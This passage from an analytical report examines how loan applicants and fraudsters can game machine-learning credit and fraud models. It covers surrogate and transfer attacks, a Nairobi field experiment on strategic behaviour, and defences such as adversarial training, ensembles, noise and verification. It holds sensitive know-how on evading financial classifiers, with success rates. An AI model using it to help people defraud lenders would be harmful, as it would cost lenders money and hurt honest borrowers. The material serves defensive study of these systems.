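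| Data and detector | Frauds missed without an attack | Imitation | FRAUD-RLA, first 300 frauds | FRAUD-RLA, first 4,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | 18% | 26% | 24% | 28% |
| Simulated, neural network | 19% | 33% | 80% | 97% |
| Real, random forest | 9% | 34% | 46% | 64% |
| Real, neural network | 10% | 26% | 88% | 96% |

The imitation column is more useful for lending because each imitation attack is a separate attempt that uses no earlier decisions, like a single loan application. These attacks raised the share of missed frauds by 8 to 25 percentage points. Learning from hundreds of decisions raised that share far more against the neural networks, but a loan applicant cannot do that.

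These figures are only a rough guide to real card fraud. Most features in the public data are anonymized, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker controlled. Lunghi and colleagues also say that FRAUD-RLA is not ready for use against a real system, partly because it does not handle categorical fields or limits on how often someone can attempt a fraud.

The difference between payments and loans matters even when the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. If each altered transaction has a 13.6 per cent chance of acceptance, as in the production test, and the outcomes are independent, a thief who tries ten stolen cards has a 77 per cent chance of at least one success, while a loan applicant with one attempt has a 13.6 per cent chance.

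Repeated attempts also give the bank more chances to catch the attacker. When Carminati and colleagues planned 20 transfers per victim, the random forest missed 63 per cent of the transfers submitted, yet the bank detected the attack on 93 per cent of victims. For a lender that decides once, the relevant figure is the 63 per cent, because the lender won't see a series of applications that might reveal the attacker. Overdrafts fall between the two cases, since a customer can ask again but does so under the same identity.

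### What confidentiality hides

Banks' need for secrecy limits what outsiders can check. A confidentiality agreement prevented Ghamizi and colleagues from publishing the bank's features and constraints, so the examples in their paper are substitutes of similar complexity. Readers can't judge whether a customer could change the 16 mutable features, or how much it would cost. The bank confirmed that many of the altered requests were valid, but nobody else can repeat that check. The researchers published their code with LendingClub data in place of the bank's, so others can test the method but can't verify the 8.45 per cent result.

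Cartella and colleagues withhold more, reporting only the final counts from the production test. Outsiders therefore don't know what kind of transactions the system handled, how the researchers selected the 44 frauds, which fields they changed or how well the surrogate matched the target. They also don't say how many of the 44 the system would have accepted unaltered. If it would have accepted any, the 13.6 per cent overstates what the attack achieved.

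Carminati and colleagues describe their features and detectors in detail but do not name the bank. Fursov and colleagues published their code and links to the data, so other researchers can check their results. However, they attacked models they had built themselves, not ones the three institutions used to make decisions.

Institutions can also decide which results become public. A bank that finds a serious weakness has good reason to keep it secret, and one whose model resists every attack may see no need to publish. The published success rates therefore can't show how vulnerable banks' models are on average.

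## Field evidence of how loan applicants game lenders

In the tests on banks' data, the attackers were researchers who understood machine learning. Few loan applicants have that training or a dataset to practise on, so separate evidence is needed of how they behave when money depends on a model. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the most detailed evidence, from a field experiment in Nairobi that imitated digital credit. Digital credit is a type of small loan, common in Kenya, for which the lender scores applicants by how they use their phones.

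Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid participants according to what a model predicted about them.

### An app that pays for behaviour

The researchers recruited 1,557 adults, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. Each Wednesday, participants who opted in received a "challenge" that set out how they could earn money over the following six days. They received the payment by mobile money a week later.

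In control weeks, the payment did not depend on behaviour. In other weeks, a simple challenge rewarded one behaviour, for instance by paying 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The last stage, which ran into January 2020, used complex challenges that offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified the participant as, say, a high earner or an intelligent person. The app used a linear formula based on at most three behaviours.

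The researchers randomly chose which participants could see the formula. Some were told only what the app was meant to predict and how much they could earn. Others saw the formula in plain language and had a calculator that showed the payment for any combination of behaviours, which put them in the position of a white-box attacker. A single-query attacker with a surrogate would know less than these participants but more than those without the formula, who had no surrogate either.

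### Measuring what each change costs

To predict how people would respond to a formula, the researchers first had to know how hard each behaviour is to change. They assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square, so the first extra phone call is easy and each further one is harder. If changing a behaviour by Δ costs ½cΔ² and the formula pays β for each unit, the participant gains most at:

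Δ = β / c

The researchers observed each person's natural behaviour during the control weeks. In the simple challenges, they then assigned rewards at random and estimated the cost, c, from how much behaviour changed. The last column of the table shows a reward of one cent divided by the estimated cost.

| Behaviour over a week | Estimated c (cents per action squared) | Predicted increase for one cent per action |
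|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people outside the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Number of people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

If paid one cent per text, the participant would earn 29 cents from the extra messages for about 14 cents' worth of effort and expense. Behaviours that depend on other people cost more to change, as do complicated ones, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day.

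The squared cost implies that doubling the reward doubles the change in behaviour. The data roughly fitted this, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards. Björkegren and colleagues also tested whether paying for one behaviour changed others. Paying for missed incoming calls led people to send more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring. Most such effects were too uncertain to use, so the final model treats each behaviour separately.

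People differed widely in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 per cent easier on average. Differences the survey didn't explain were larger, and someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### A formula that allows for gaming

Let y be the payment a person should receive given their true characteristics, and x₀ their natural behaviour. A standard linear model chooses a constant α and weights β to minimise the average of:

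(y − α − β · x₀)²

The strategy-robust rule replaces natural behaviour with the behaviour that the weights themselves will produce:

(y − α − β · (x₀ + C⁻¹β))²

C contains the costs of changing each behaviour, and these costs may differ between people. The rule is somewhat less accurate on unmanipulated data but more accurate once people respond to it.

Gaming does damage mainly when some people find it easier than others, because the model can't distinguish high earners who make many calls from people who make many calls because it's easy for them. If every participant made five extra calls, the researchers could lower the constant and pay the same amounts as before.

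A small example shows why the rule shrinks its weights. Suppose the correct payment equals a single behaviour, with a variance of 1 across people. Each person shifts that behaviour by βm, where m is their ease of changing it and also has a variance of 1, independent of their natural behaviour. The shift alters the payment by β²m, since the weight determines both how much people change and how much each change pays. Once the constant has absorbed the average shift, the mean squared error is:

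(1 − β)² + β⁴

A standard model sets the weight β to 1, which gives an error of 1. The best β is about 0.59, which gives an error of 0.29. With this lower weight, the model makes less use of real differences between people but also gives them less reason to game it.

The formulas for predicting income show a similar adjustment. The standard formula, fitted with LASSO (a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors), paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust formula kept most of the payment for calls, at 0.54 cents, but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents. It left out texts received and deducted 0.12 cents for each evening text.

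Retraining an ordinary model whenever applicants learn to game it may never make it accurate, as Björkegren and colleagues showed by simulating a severe case. The standard model had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the manipulated data cut the error to 1,491, but the next round raised it to 4,215. After 1,000 rounds, the model was still switching between different sets of weights. The robust rule had an error of 6.86.

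Those numbers reflect parameters the researchers chose to make manipulation difficult. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, about four rounds of retraining performed nearly as well as the robust rule. Further rounds made the predictions worse, slightly for income but considerably for intelligence.

### What happened when people saw the formula

The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what a participant received and what they should have received given their true characteristics. The results below are averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

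| Condition | Standard formula | Strategy-robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard formula's error by 23 per cent and the robust formula's by about 11 per cent. A policymaker who switched from the hidden standard formula to the disclosed robust one would see error rise by 9.3 per cent. The robust formula's advantage over the standard one was statistically significant when participants could see the formula, but not when they couldn't. For income alone, the advantage wasn't significant in either case.

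People mostly failed to game the formula when it was hidden, which is the more relevant case for a lender that keeps its model secret. Across the behaviours in all the complex challenges, only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes went in the direction that paid more, compared with about three-quarters when the formula was disclosed. Most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but the contrast suggests that intuition is a poor substitute for a surrogate model. In the income challenge, participants who could not see the formula appeared to send more texts, even though the formula deducted money for them.

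This matches the behavior of the simulated Prosper applicants in the theory section, who made seemingly arbitrary changes when they had few examples to learn from. But secrecy helped the decision-maker in Nairobi, whereas it made the lender's decisions worse in the main Prosper simulation. The form of the reward may explain the difference. With a linear payment, a wrong guess costs a participant a few cents, while a creditworthy applicant who stops just short of an approval threshold loses the whole loan.

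Two features of the design affect how strongly the experiment supports the robust rule. The researchers favoured characteristics for which the standard and robust formulas differed noticeably, according to the online appendix of Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026). They added this criterion after registering their plan for the experiment. It made the comparison more informative for the money spent, but the average advantage is probably larger than it would be for characteristics picked at random.

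The models were also weak before any gaming, with phone use explaining only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or in the intelligence measure. Such a model reduces the typical error by 1 to 2 per cent compared with paying everyone the average, so even modest gaming can add more error than the model removes. Lenders with repayment histories should have stronger predictors, so the percentages from Nairobi may not apply to them.

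### From paid participants to borrowers

Participants stood to gain less than the headline reward of $10. Those who saw the income formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts than in control weeks, though both estimates are imprecise. At the standard formula's weights, these changes would add around 15 cents to an average payment of $3.34. An applicant who needs a loan for school fees might try much harder to game the formula.

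A threshold would also change who responds. Under the linear formula, everyone could earn a little more by changing their behaviour, whatever their starting point. With a threshold, a borrower just short of it could gain a loan with a few calls, while one far below it would gain nothing from the same effort. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which behaviours people can change than of how many applicants would change them.

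Participants also could not lie, because the app recorded what they did. They could earn more only by using their phones differently, much as a borrower might pay down a credit card before applying. They risked no debt, committed no fraud and agreed in advance to be monitored. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about applicants who misstate their income.

Many lenders would also struggle to repeat the exercise because they see each applicant only once. Without control weeks, they can't compare a person's natural and manipulated behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues suggest using the population average in place of each person's natural behaviour. The lender would still need to vary the rewards for different behaviours at random and tell applicants about them.

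They tested the idea by keeping one randomly chosen week for each participant and repeating the draw many times. The average of these cost estimates correlated at 0.9987 with the estimates from the full data. But a lender would have only one such sample, and single samples can be noisy. Some indicated that technical skill made gaming easier, and others that it made it harder.

As a cheaper alternative to measuring costs in the field, the researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards for different behaviours. These predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a robust formula based on the predictions recovered about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

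### What borrowers have done to real lenders

The reported case closest to a model-based attack on a lender also comes from digital credit in Africa. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg article about a man who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals. He worked out how the algorithm made its decisions, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

The SIM cards let him get many decisions from the lender, so this was a query-based attack, not a single-query one. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether he built a statistical model or just noticed patterns. But he thought the lender's algorithm was worth months of preparation, and his case shows that allowing only one decision per account is a weak limit if a person can open 30 accounts.

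Having more than one SIM card is not unusual in Kenya. The Pulitzer Center describes residents of western Kenya who receive money through other people's mobile wallets or their own extra SIM cards so that lenders can't deduct overdue debts from it. These borrowers are avoiding repayment, and nothing in the account suggests that they are testing a credit model. Even so, a lender that identifies people by phone number could mistake one returning borrower for several new ones.

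*How fraudsters are gaming online lenders* (Crosman, 2017) describes a related problem in the United States called loan stacking, in which someone takes out several online loans in quick succession, before the first appears in their credit file. Each lender's model may assess the file correctly, but the file is out of date. A perfect forecaster working from the same file would make the same mistake, so stacking exploits the lender's data rather than its classifier.

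Other borrowers try to look better by honest means. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which wanting a larger digital loan was among the five main reasons for saving in a mobile money account. Some of these savers will have become safer borrowers. Others may withdraw the money as soon as the loan arrives, but the two groups' balances would look the same on the day they apply.

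False documents are a more direct way to mislead a lender. But even an accurate count of forged payslips would be weak evidence about attacks on models, because it would not show how many applicants chose their false figures with a particular model in mind.

In the 2023 version of the Nairobi paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren and colleagues report that several lenders restricted lending after borrowers manipulated their systems. This suggests that the losses were large enough to notice, but it doesn't show whether the borrowers had fooled a classifier, opened duplicate accounts or lied about facts the lender failed to check.

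### How lenders see the problem

Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, followed data scientists and product teams building credit models at start-ups, banks and telecoms companies in Nairobi between February and November 2025. They describe credit scoring as continuous work under uncertainty, in which teams have to find substitutes for missing credit records, decide what counts as risk and negotiate over whether a model performs well enough.

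Default rates on Kenyan digital loans have reached 40 per cent, and borrowers change SIM cards or take new loans to pay off old ones. Lenders have responded by using more algorithmic scoring and new kinds of data. Mwesigwa and colleagues draw on earlier research that treats gaming as a normal part of how such systems operate, because users' responses change both how the system behaves and what counts as good performance.

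They also found that staff use discretion in acting on the models' predictions. This makes a surrogate less useful, because an attacker who predicts the score correctly may still not know what the lender will do with it. When a loan goes wrong, the model may have misjudged the borrower, but someone may also have overridden it or set the threshold too low.

### Why a successful attack would look like an ordinary default

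None of these cases involves an applicant who trained a surrogate model on outside data and then submitted a single optimised application. Their absence is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because even a successful one would leave little trace. The lender would see a plausible application with a good score, followed by missed payments. Every lender has many such records, since some borrowers with good scores lose their jobs or fall ill. If the attacker repaid, the lender would have no reason to look at the application again. If the attack failed, the lender would record an ordinary refusal.

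The total number of defaults may not reveal the attacks. Suppose a lender approves 10,000 loans and expects 15 per cent of them to default. Even if defaults were independent, the number would vary around 1,500 with a standard deviation of about 36. If 50 of the approved applicants had fooled the model and 30 of those defaulted, the expected total would rise by only about 23, and a slight economic downturn could easily add more.

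The attacks would be easier to detect if they clustered among the best scores, where an attacker who wants a safe margin would aim. Suppose all 50 attacks were among 2,000 loans that the model gave a 5 per cent chance of default. The lender would expect 100 defaults and get about 128, nearly three standard deviations too many. That would show that the model underestimated the risk of the borrowers it rated safest, but a change in the kind of people applying could produce the same pattern.

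Björkegren and colleagues could recognise gaming because they had recorded people's behaviour before any reward depended on it and had independent measures of the characteristics the app was estimating. A lender usually has only the application the person chose to submit. To confirm a surrogate attack, investigators would probably need evidence from the attacker's side, such as the surrogate itself, a file of rejected drafts or a broker's instructions to clients.

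## Experiments with defences built into the model

A lender that can't recognise successful attacks afterwards may try to train a model that is harder to fool. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains the model on deliberately altered inputs with their correct labels. Some results in earlier sections were encouraging. In the LendingClub tests by Simonetto and colleagues, for example, adversarial training stopped nearly all the surrogate-only attacks on two of three models. But a good result can also come from a weak test, and adversarial training may worsen the model's decisions about unaltered applications.

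### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce its average loss L on recorded examples. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst alteration of each example:

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here δ is the alteration, S is the set of alterations the attacker may make, and y is the true label. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model to find harmful alterations and updating the model to classify the altered records correctly.

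Suppose the model gives a borrower who defaulted a 40 per cent chance of default, and the attack alters the borrower's data so that the model gives only 20 per cent. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, it rises from 0.92 to 1.61. The update changes the parameters to reduce this loss. The next attack has to use the updated model, because its weaknesses may have changed.

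For a linear score, the worst alteration has a simple form. If an attacker can move each mutable field by up to ε, the most the score can rise is:

Δs = ε · Σ|w_j|

The attacker's gain is ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the mutable fields. With weights of 2 on income and −3 on card utilisation, and ε = 0.1, the gain is 0.5. Adversarial training penalises these weights and so tends to shrink them, as the strategy-robust rule did in Nairobi. The gain can never be negative, so a linear model can't catch more defaulters after an attack designed for it than before.

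*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this continuous process from two others that need less computation. Adversarial retraining generates altered records once, adds them to the original data and trains the model again. It also works for decision trees. Adversarial fine-tuning begins with ordinary training and uses altered records only in the later rounds. For a neural network, the continuous process takes about eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

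### Attacks on three LendingClub models

Niewzwaag and colleagues, at the University of Twente, tested adversarial training on a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer adapted to tables. They used four ways of altering the mutable fields:

- The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step and moves each field by the same amount, 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that favours approval.
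- Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps but stays within the same limit.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary, by repeatedly treating the boundary as if it were flat.
- Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen numbers to their lowest or highest value and swaps categories at random.

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool are white-box attacks because they need the model's gradients. Salt-and-pepper noise doesn't need them and is closer to data corruption than to a deliberate attack. The table shows default recall for the models without a defence.

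| Model | Unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% | 73.7% |
| Neural network | 77.3% | 69.8% | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| Transformer | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |

The logistic regression missed 24 per cent of defaulters before any attack, 35 per cent after FGSM and 44 per cent after DeepFool. Overall, PGD had almost exactly the same effect as FGSM. On the logistic regression their results were identical, as expected, because a linear model's gradient never changes direction and both attacks end at the same point. Only three of the four attacks were therefore distinct for that model.

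The DeepFool results are less reliable. In a separate set of averages in the paper's appendix, default recall under DeepFool is 64.4 per cent for the neural network and 60.2 per cent for the transformer, a gap of four points rather than about 25. DeepFool should also have defeated the logistic regression completely, since a linear model's boundary really is flat. Something in the set-up must have limited the attack, perhaps a restriction on the range of each field, so a missed-default rate of 44 per cent is not a worst case.

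### Why the best results mislead

The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture of 80 per cent unaltered and 20 per cent altered records. They used one kind of alteration at a time, and in a final version combined all four. These are the results for the transformer:

| Training | Default recall, unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper | Good borrowers approved, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
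| Ordinary | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| FGSM | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% | 88.6% |
| PGD | 73.9% | 94.3% | 72.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% |
| DeepFool | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% | 86.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 72.5% | 62.5% | 46.7% | 70.3% | 86.1% |
| Mixed | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 84.3% |

After FGSM training, the transformer identified 94 per cent of the defaulters whose data the attack had altered, but only 68 per cent of those whose data was unaltered. The alterations therefore made defaulters much easier to identify. If the training had only made the model resistant to the attack, the two rates would be about the same.

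The explanation is that the gradient-based attacks altered only defaulters, as shown by the share of good borrowers approved, which is the same to three decimal places with and without those attacks. FGSM also changed the fields by a fixed amount, leaving a recognisable trace that always meant default. Niewzwaag and colleagues similarly write that the fixed change causes a partial shift in the data that the retrained model learns to recognise, which makes the altered defaulters easier to separate.

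Learning this pattern may also have made the model too lenient towards everyone else. Suppose 200 of 1,000 borrowers default, and altered versions replace 40 of those 200 records in the training data. Only 160 of the 960 unaltered records are defaults, so they suggest a default risk of about 17 per cent, although the true rate is 20 per cent.

Researchers had seen this effect in image classifiers a decade earlier. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) called it label leaking and advised against evaluating defences with FGSM or any other attack that uses the true label. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (2019) suggests that the network probably learns to identify FGSM's predictable changes.

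A further problem is that, after FGSM training, the logistic regression model caught 71.0 per cent of unaltered defaulters but 86.8 per cent of altered ones. Under the formula for a linear score, this can't happen if the attack was designed for the retrained model. The researchers apparently prepared the altered records on another model, most likely the ordinary one, then tested the retrained model on them.

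This makes the test closer to a single-query attack, in which the attacker also has to use a different model, but it is no longer a white-box test of the defence. The retrained logistic regression must have learned to penalise some changes that the ordinary model rewarded. An attacker who knew this could make the opposite change. If the model had learned to lower the score for a higher income, for example, understating income would raise it.

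A lender would also have to consider how the defence affects unaltered applications. If a share q of defaulters used FGSM, the ordinary transformer would catch 75.9 − 10.3q per cent of all defaulters and the FGSM-trained one 68.4 + 26.0q per cent, so the defence would catch more only if q exceeded about 21 per cent. This comparison slightly understates the FGSM-trained model's performance, because that model also approved more good borrowers, so the lender could raise its approval threshold and catch some of the defaulters it missed.

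Mixed training reduced recall on unaltered defaulters much less. The transformer's fell by less than a percentage point, and the break-even share was only about 3 per cent. The researchers consider this the most balanced defence for the neural network and the transformer. However, the mixed version caught 95 per cent of FGSM-altered defaulters but only 75 per cent of unaltered ones, so it too had evidently learned to recognise the alteration.

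The results for DeepFool training are less impressive but more believable. The transformer's recall stayed between 70.6 and 72.2 per cent in every test, while the ordinary version's ranged from 50.5 to 75.9 per cent. Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute this stability to a real strengthening of the decision boundary, because DeepFool's changes vary between applicants and leave no fixed pattern for the model to learn.

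No test included good borrowers who had made the changes found by the gradient-based attacks. Ana, the applicant in the first section who paid off her credit cards, would have some of the same changes in her application as an altered defaulter. A model that treats those changes as a sign of default might refuse her because her finances had improved.

### Fields, scales and zip codes

The choice of fields also limits how far the Twente results apply to real applicants. Niewzwaag and colleagues treat card balances and utilisation as self-reported, but an applicant could not carry out the whole simulated attack through false statements alone if the lender took these figures from a credit bureau.

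Other choices may make the attacks look weaker than they would be in practice. LendingClub's own grade and interest rate, both inputs to the models, stayed fixed during the attacks, although the interest rate correlated more strongly with repayment than any other numerical field. An applicant who overstates their income may also receive a better grade and a lower rate, so one false statement could influence the final model in several ways.

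The size of the changes is also hard to interpret. A step of 0.1 means a tenth of a field's range, but the researchers removed extreme values before scaling the data and do not report the ranges that remained. The highest income in the original data was about $8.7 million, which would have made one step about $870,000. If the highest remaining income were $250,000, one step would still add $25,000 to an average income of about $74,000.

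The zip codes may also not be genuine. The three ordinary models separated defaulters from good borrowers unusually well, with an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers repeated the study on loans from Prosper, using states instead of zip codes, the AUC was about 0.70. They also dropped job titles because there were too many, yet gave each zip code its own column, which suggests that the data contained few zip codes.

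An artificial zip-code column that happened to reveal the outcome could explain both observations, but so could real differences between the datasets. The paper does not report default rates by zip code or results without that column, either of which would help distinguish the two explanations. If the column is artificial, the models' baseline accuracy and their apparent resistance to attacks on other fields would both be too high.

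But the zip codes can't explain the misleading defence results, because the same pattern appeared on Prosper. After FGSM training, the neural network's AUC there was 0.705 on unaltered records and 0.811 on FGSM-altered ones.

### Passing changes through to calculated fields

FGSM changes income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, although the ratio depends on income. The applicant from the first section earns $60,000, pays $1,200 a month on debts and has a ratio of 24 per cent. If an attack raises the income to $85,000 and lowers the ratio to 19 per cent, the record implies payments of $1,346 a month. The applicant's debts haven't changed, so the lender would calculate a ratio of 17 per cent, and the model would be training on a record that it will never receive in use.

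In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai simulated card-fraud attacks by altering only the details a fraudster controls, then updating the features that depend on them. For example, if a card's payments over the past hour total $1,200 and the attack cuts the latest one from $100 to $50, the total becomes $1,150.

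The effects of changing a payment's time are harder to work out, because different earlier payments then fall within the past hour or week. For features based on many transactions, such as a large shop's monthly sales, the researchers looked up the average value at the new time. For features based on few transactions, they trained models to predict the new value and discarded features that the models predicted badly.

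They also gave each change a cost, based on interviews with fraud experts. Disguising a network connection cost 3 points, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a completely different card 49. The training then followed a loop:

1. Train a set of boosted trees on unaltered transactions.
2. Attack a sample of the frauds, looking for the affordable changes that lower the fraud score most.
3. Update all the calculated features and add more trees, trained on data that include the altered frauds.
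4. Attack the updated model again on separate data, and repeat until its performance stops improving.

The fresh attack in the last step avoids the problem in the Twente tests. Melo and colleagues point out that in their set-up, a model can't perform better on attacked data than on unaltered data, because the search never accepts a change that makes a fraud easier to detect.

The method was tested on about 34 million online card payments from a payment network. Moderate attacks cut the ordinary model's performance by about 30 per cent, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage, but performance on unaltered payments fell by 4 to 7 per cent, with the largest losses in models trained on the most aggressive attacks. A model trained only on cheap changes resisted small attacks better than one trained on all changes.

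That last result is useful for a lender, because a loan applicant has no equivalent of switching to another stolen card. Training against attacks that applicants can't make would reduce accuracy for little benefit. The Feedzai figures don't apply to loans, partly because the simulated fraudster could see the model's score for each change. But a lender could easily adapt the method by altering the stated income, recalculating the debt-to-income ratio and leaving the credit file unchanged.

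### Whether training attacks have to be realistic

Realistic alterations take longer to generate than unrealistic ones, so a lender might hope that training its model on unrealistic ones would be enough. To test this approach, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained models on unrealistic alterations of text, network traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and Windows malware, then attacked the models with realistic alterations. The table shows how many altered inputs the models still classified correctly.

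| Task | Realistic attack | Ordinary model | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | Replace words with synonyms | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic, one dataset | Change traffic within network rules | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | Modify working programs | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave full protection in one case, partial protection in another and none in the third. When the researchers increased the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, the detector got no better at catching realistic attacks.

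The results depended on whether the two kinds of attack changed the inputs in similar ways. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It was between 0.88 and 0.97 for the botnet data, where both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one port. For malware it was only 0.39, and the realistic attack also changed the programs much more than the other attack did.

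One of the unrealistic malware attacks was a version of the genetic search used on the Luxembourg bank's overdraft model. It satisfied all the relations between features that the researchers had written down, but using it to harden the model still gave no protection, because a set of valid-looking features may not correspond to any working program. This is less of a problem for a lender, since applicants enter several of the model's inputs directly.

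The lender would still have to know which changes applicants are likely to make. If they mostly overstate income, training on small changes to every field may not help much. Realistic examples can be slow to produce, though. Each realistic malware example took 45 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for the fastest unrealistic one. At that rate, 100,000 realistic examples would take 52 days on one machine. Altering a loan record and recalculating a few fields should take far less time.

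### Robust models as surrogates

Attackers can use adversarial training too. *Defense That Attacks*, published in December 2025, compared ordinary and adversarially trained image classifiers as surrogates for attacks that don't query the target. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
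|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The defended targets did better than the undefended ones against an ordinary surrogate, but much worse against an adversarially trained one. Testing the defence only with ordinary surrogates would therefore make it appear to work.

The paper's explanation is that adversarially trained models learn similar features. In a picture of an ostrich, the ordinary model relied on feather texture and patches of background, while the adversarially trained one relied on the head, body and legs. Different models may rely on different textures, but most adversarially trained models rely on the head and legs, so an attack that disrupts those features is more likely to transfer.

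A loan applicant could adversarially train a surrogate on public data without knowing anything about the lender's defence. It is unknown whether attacks prepared on it would work as well as they did against image classifiers. The image attacks could change every pixel, by up to eight times as much as the targets had seen in training, whereas an applicant can change only a few fields. A lender testing a defended model should still include attacks prepared on adversarially trained surrogates. The retrained Twente models apparently faced only attacks prepared on an ordinary model, the kind that defended image classifiers resisted best.

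### Ensembles and random decisions

Combining several models into an ensemble, another possible defence, does not by itself make a system secure. The malware detector that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested was a random forest, and Feedzai's undefended model was a set of boosted trees, so both were already ensembles.

Averaging several models cancels many of their individual quirks, which hinders an attacker who has found a quirk in one of them. But a single-query attacker doesn't know the quirks of the lender's model and has to rely on patterns that most models share. The quirks make this attack less predictable, so removing them can make it more likely to succeed.

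Suppose an altered application clears the threshold by 0.5 on the surrogate. The surrogate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each of the lender's models adds an independent quirk with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of approval is 80 per cent if the lender uses one model and 94 per cent if it averages 25. Averaging usually makes decisions about honest applicants more accurate, which is a good reason to do it, but it doesn't defend against this kind of attack.

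A stricter rule would require every model to approve the application. If an altered application has a 60 per cent chance of approval from each of three models, and their decisions are independent, its chance of passing all three is 22 per cent. But a good borrower with a 90 per cent chance from each model would have only a 73 per cent chance of passing all three. Models trained on the same loans tend to agree, so in practice the rule would block fewer altered applications and reject fewer good borrowers than these figures suggest.

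The lender could also add random noise to the score. This interferes with attacks that rely on repeated queries, because the attacker can't tell whether a change in the decision came from the altered input or from the noise. A single-query attacker doesn't compare decisions, so they only need a slightly wider margin to allow for the noise. None of the lending experiments described so far tested this, but the margin formula from the theory section gives an idea of the effect.

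Suppose the surrogate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the lender adds noise of the same size. With the costs used in that section, the attacker's best margin rises from 0.83 to 1.02, and the chance of approval falls from 95 to 93 per cent. Honest applicants near the threshold lose much more:

| Applicant | Approved without noise | Approved with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker who chooses the best margin | 95% | 93% |
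| Honest applicant, 0.25 above the threshold | 100% | 69% |
| Honest applicant, 0.25 below the threshold | 0% | 31% |

The attacker can prepare for the noise by making a larger change, while the honest applicant submits true figures and has to accept the risk that the noise will change the decision. Two people with identical applications could also receive different decisions, and the lender could give the refused applicant no reason except chance.

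Choosing one of several models at random has a similar weakness. With two models, an application that fools only one would succeed half the time, but an application that fools both would succeed whichever is chosen. When the models disagree about an honest applicant, the decision would again depend on luck.

Random decisions are more useful against a broker who learns from many clients. Suppose one version of an application scores 0.25 above the threshold and another scores 0.25 below. Without noise, a broker could tell them apart by submitting each once, for two otherwise identical clients. With the noise in the table, the broker would need to submit each version about 23 times to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

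## Verification, application limits and disclosure around the model

The retraining and random decisions in the previous section still let applicants enter any income they like. A lender can instead get the figure from the employer's payroll system or the bank account that receives the salary, so that the model uses the true income whatever the applicant writes on the form.

### Taking a field out of the applicant's hands

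On an additive scorecard, it is easy to calculate how much an attacker loses when the lender verifies a field. Let p_j(v) be the points for value v in field j, x_j the true value, and A_j the set of values the applicant can get into that field. The largest gain within reach is:

G = Σ_j max over v in A_j of [p_j(v) − p_j(x_j)]

Verification shrinks A_j to the single value x_j, so that field adds nothing to the gain.

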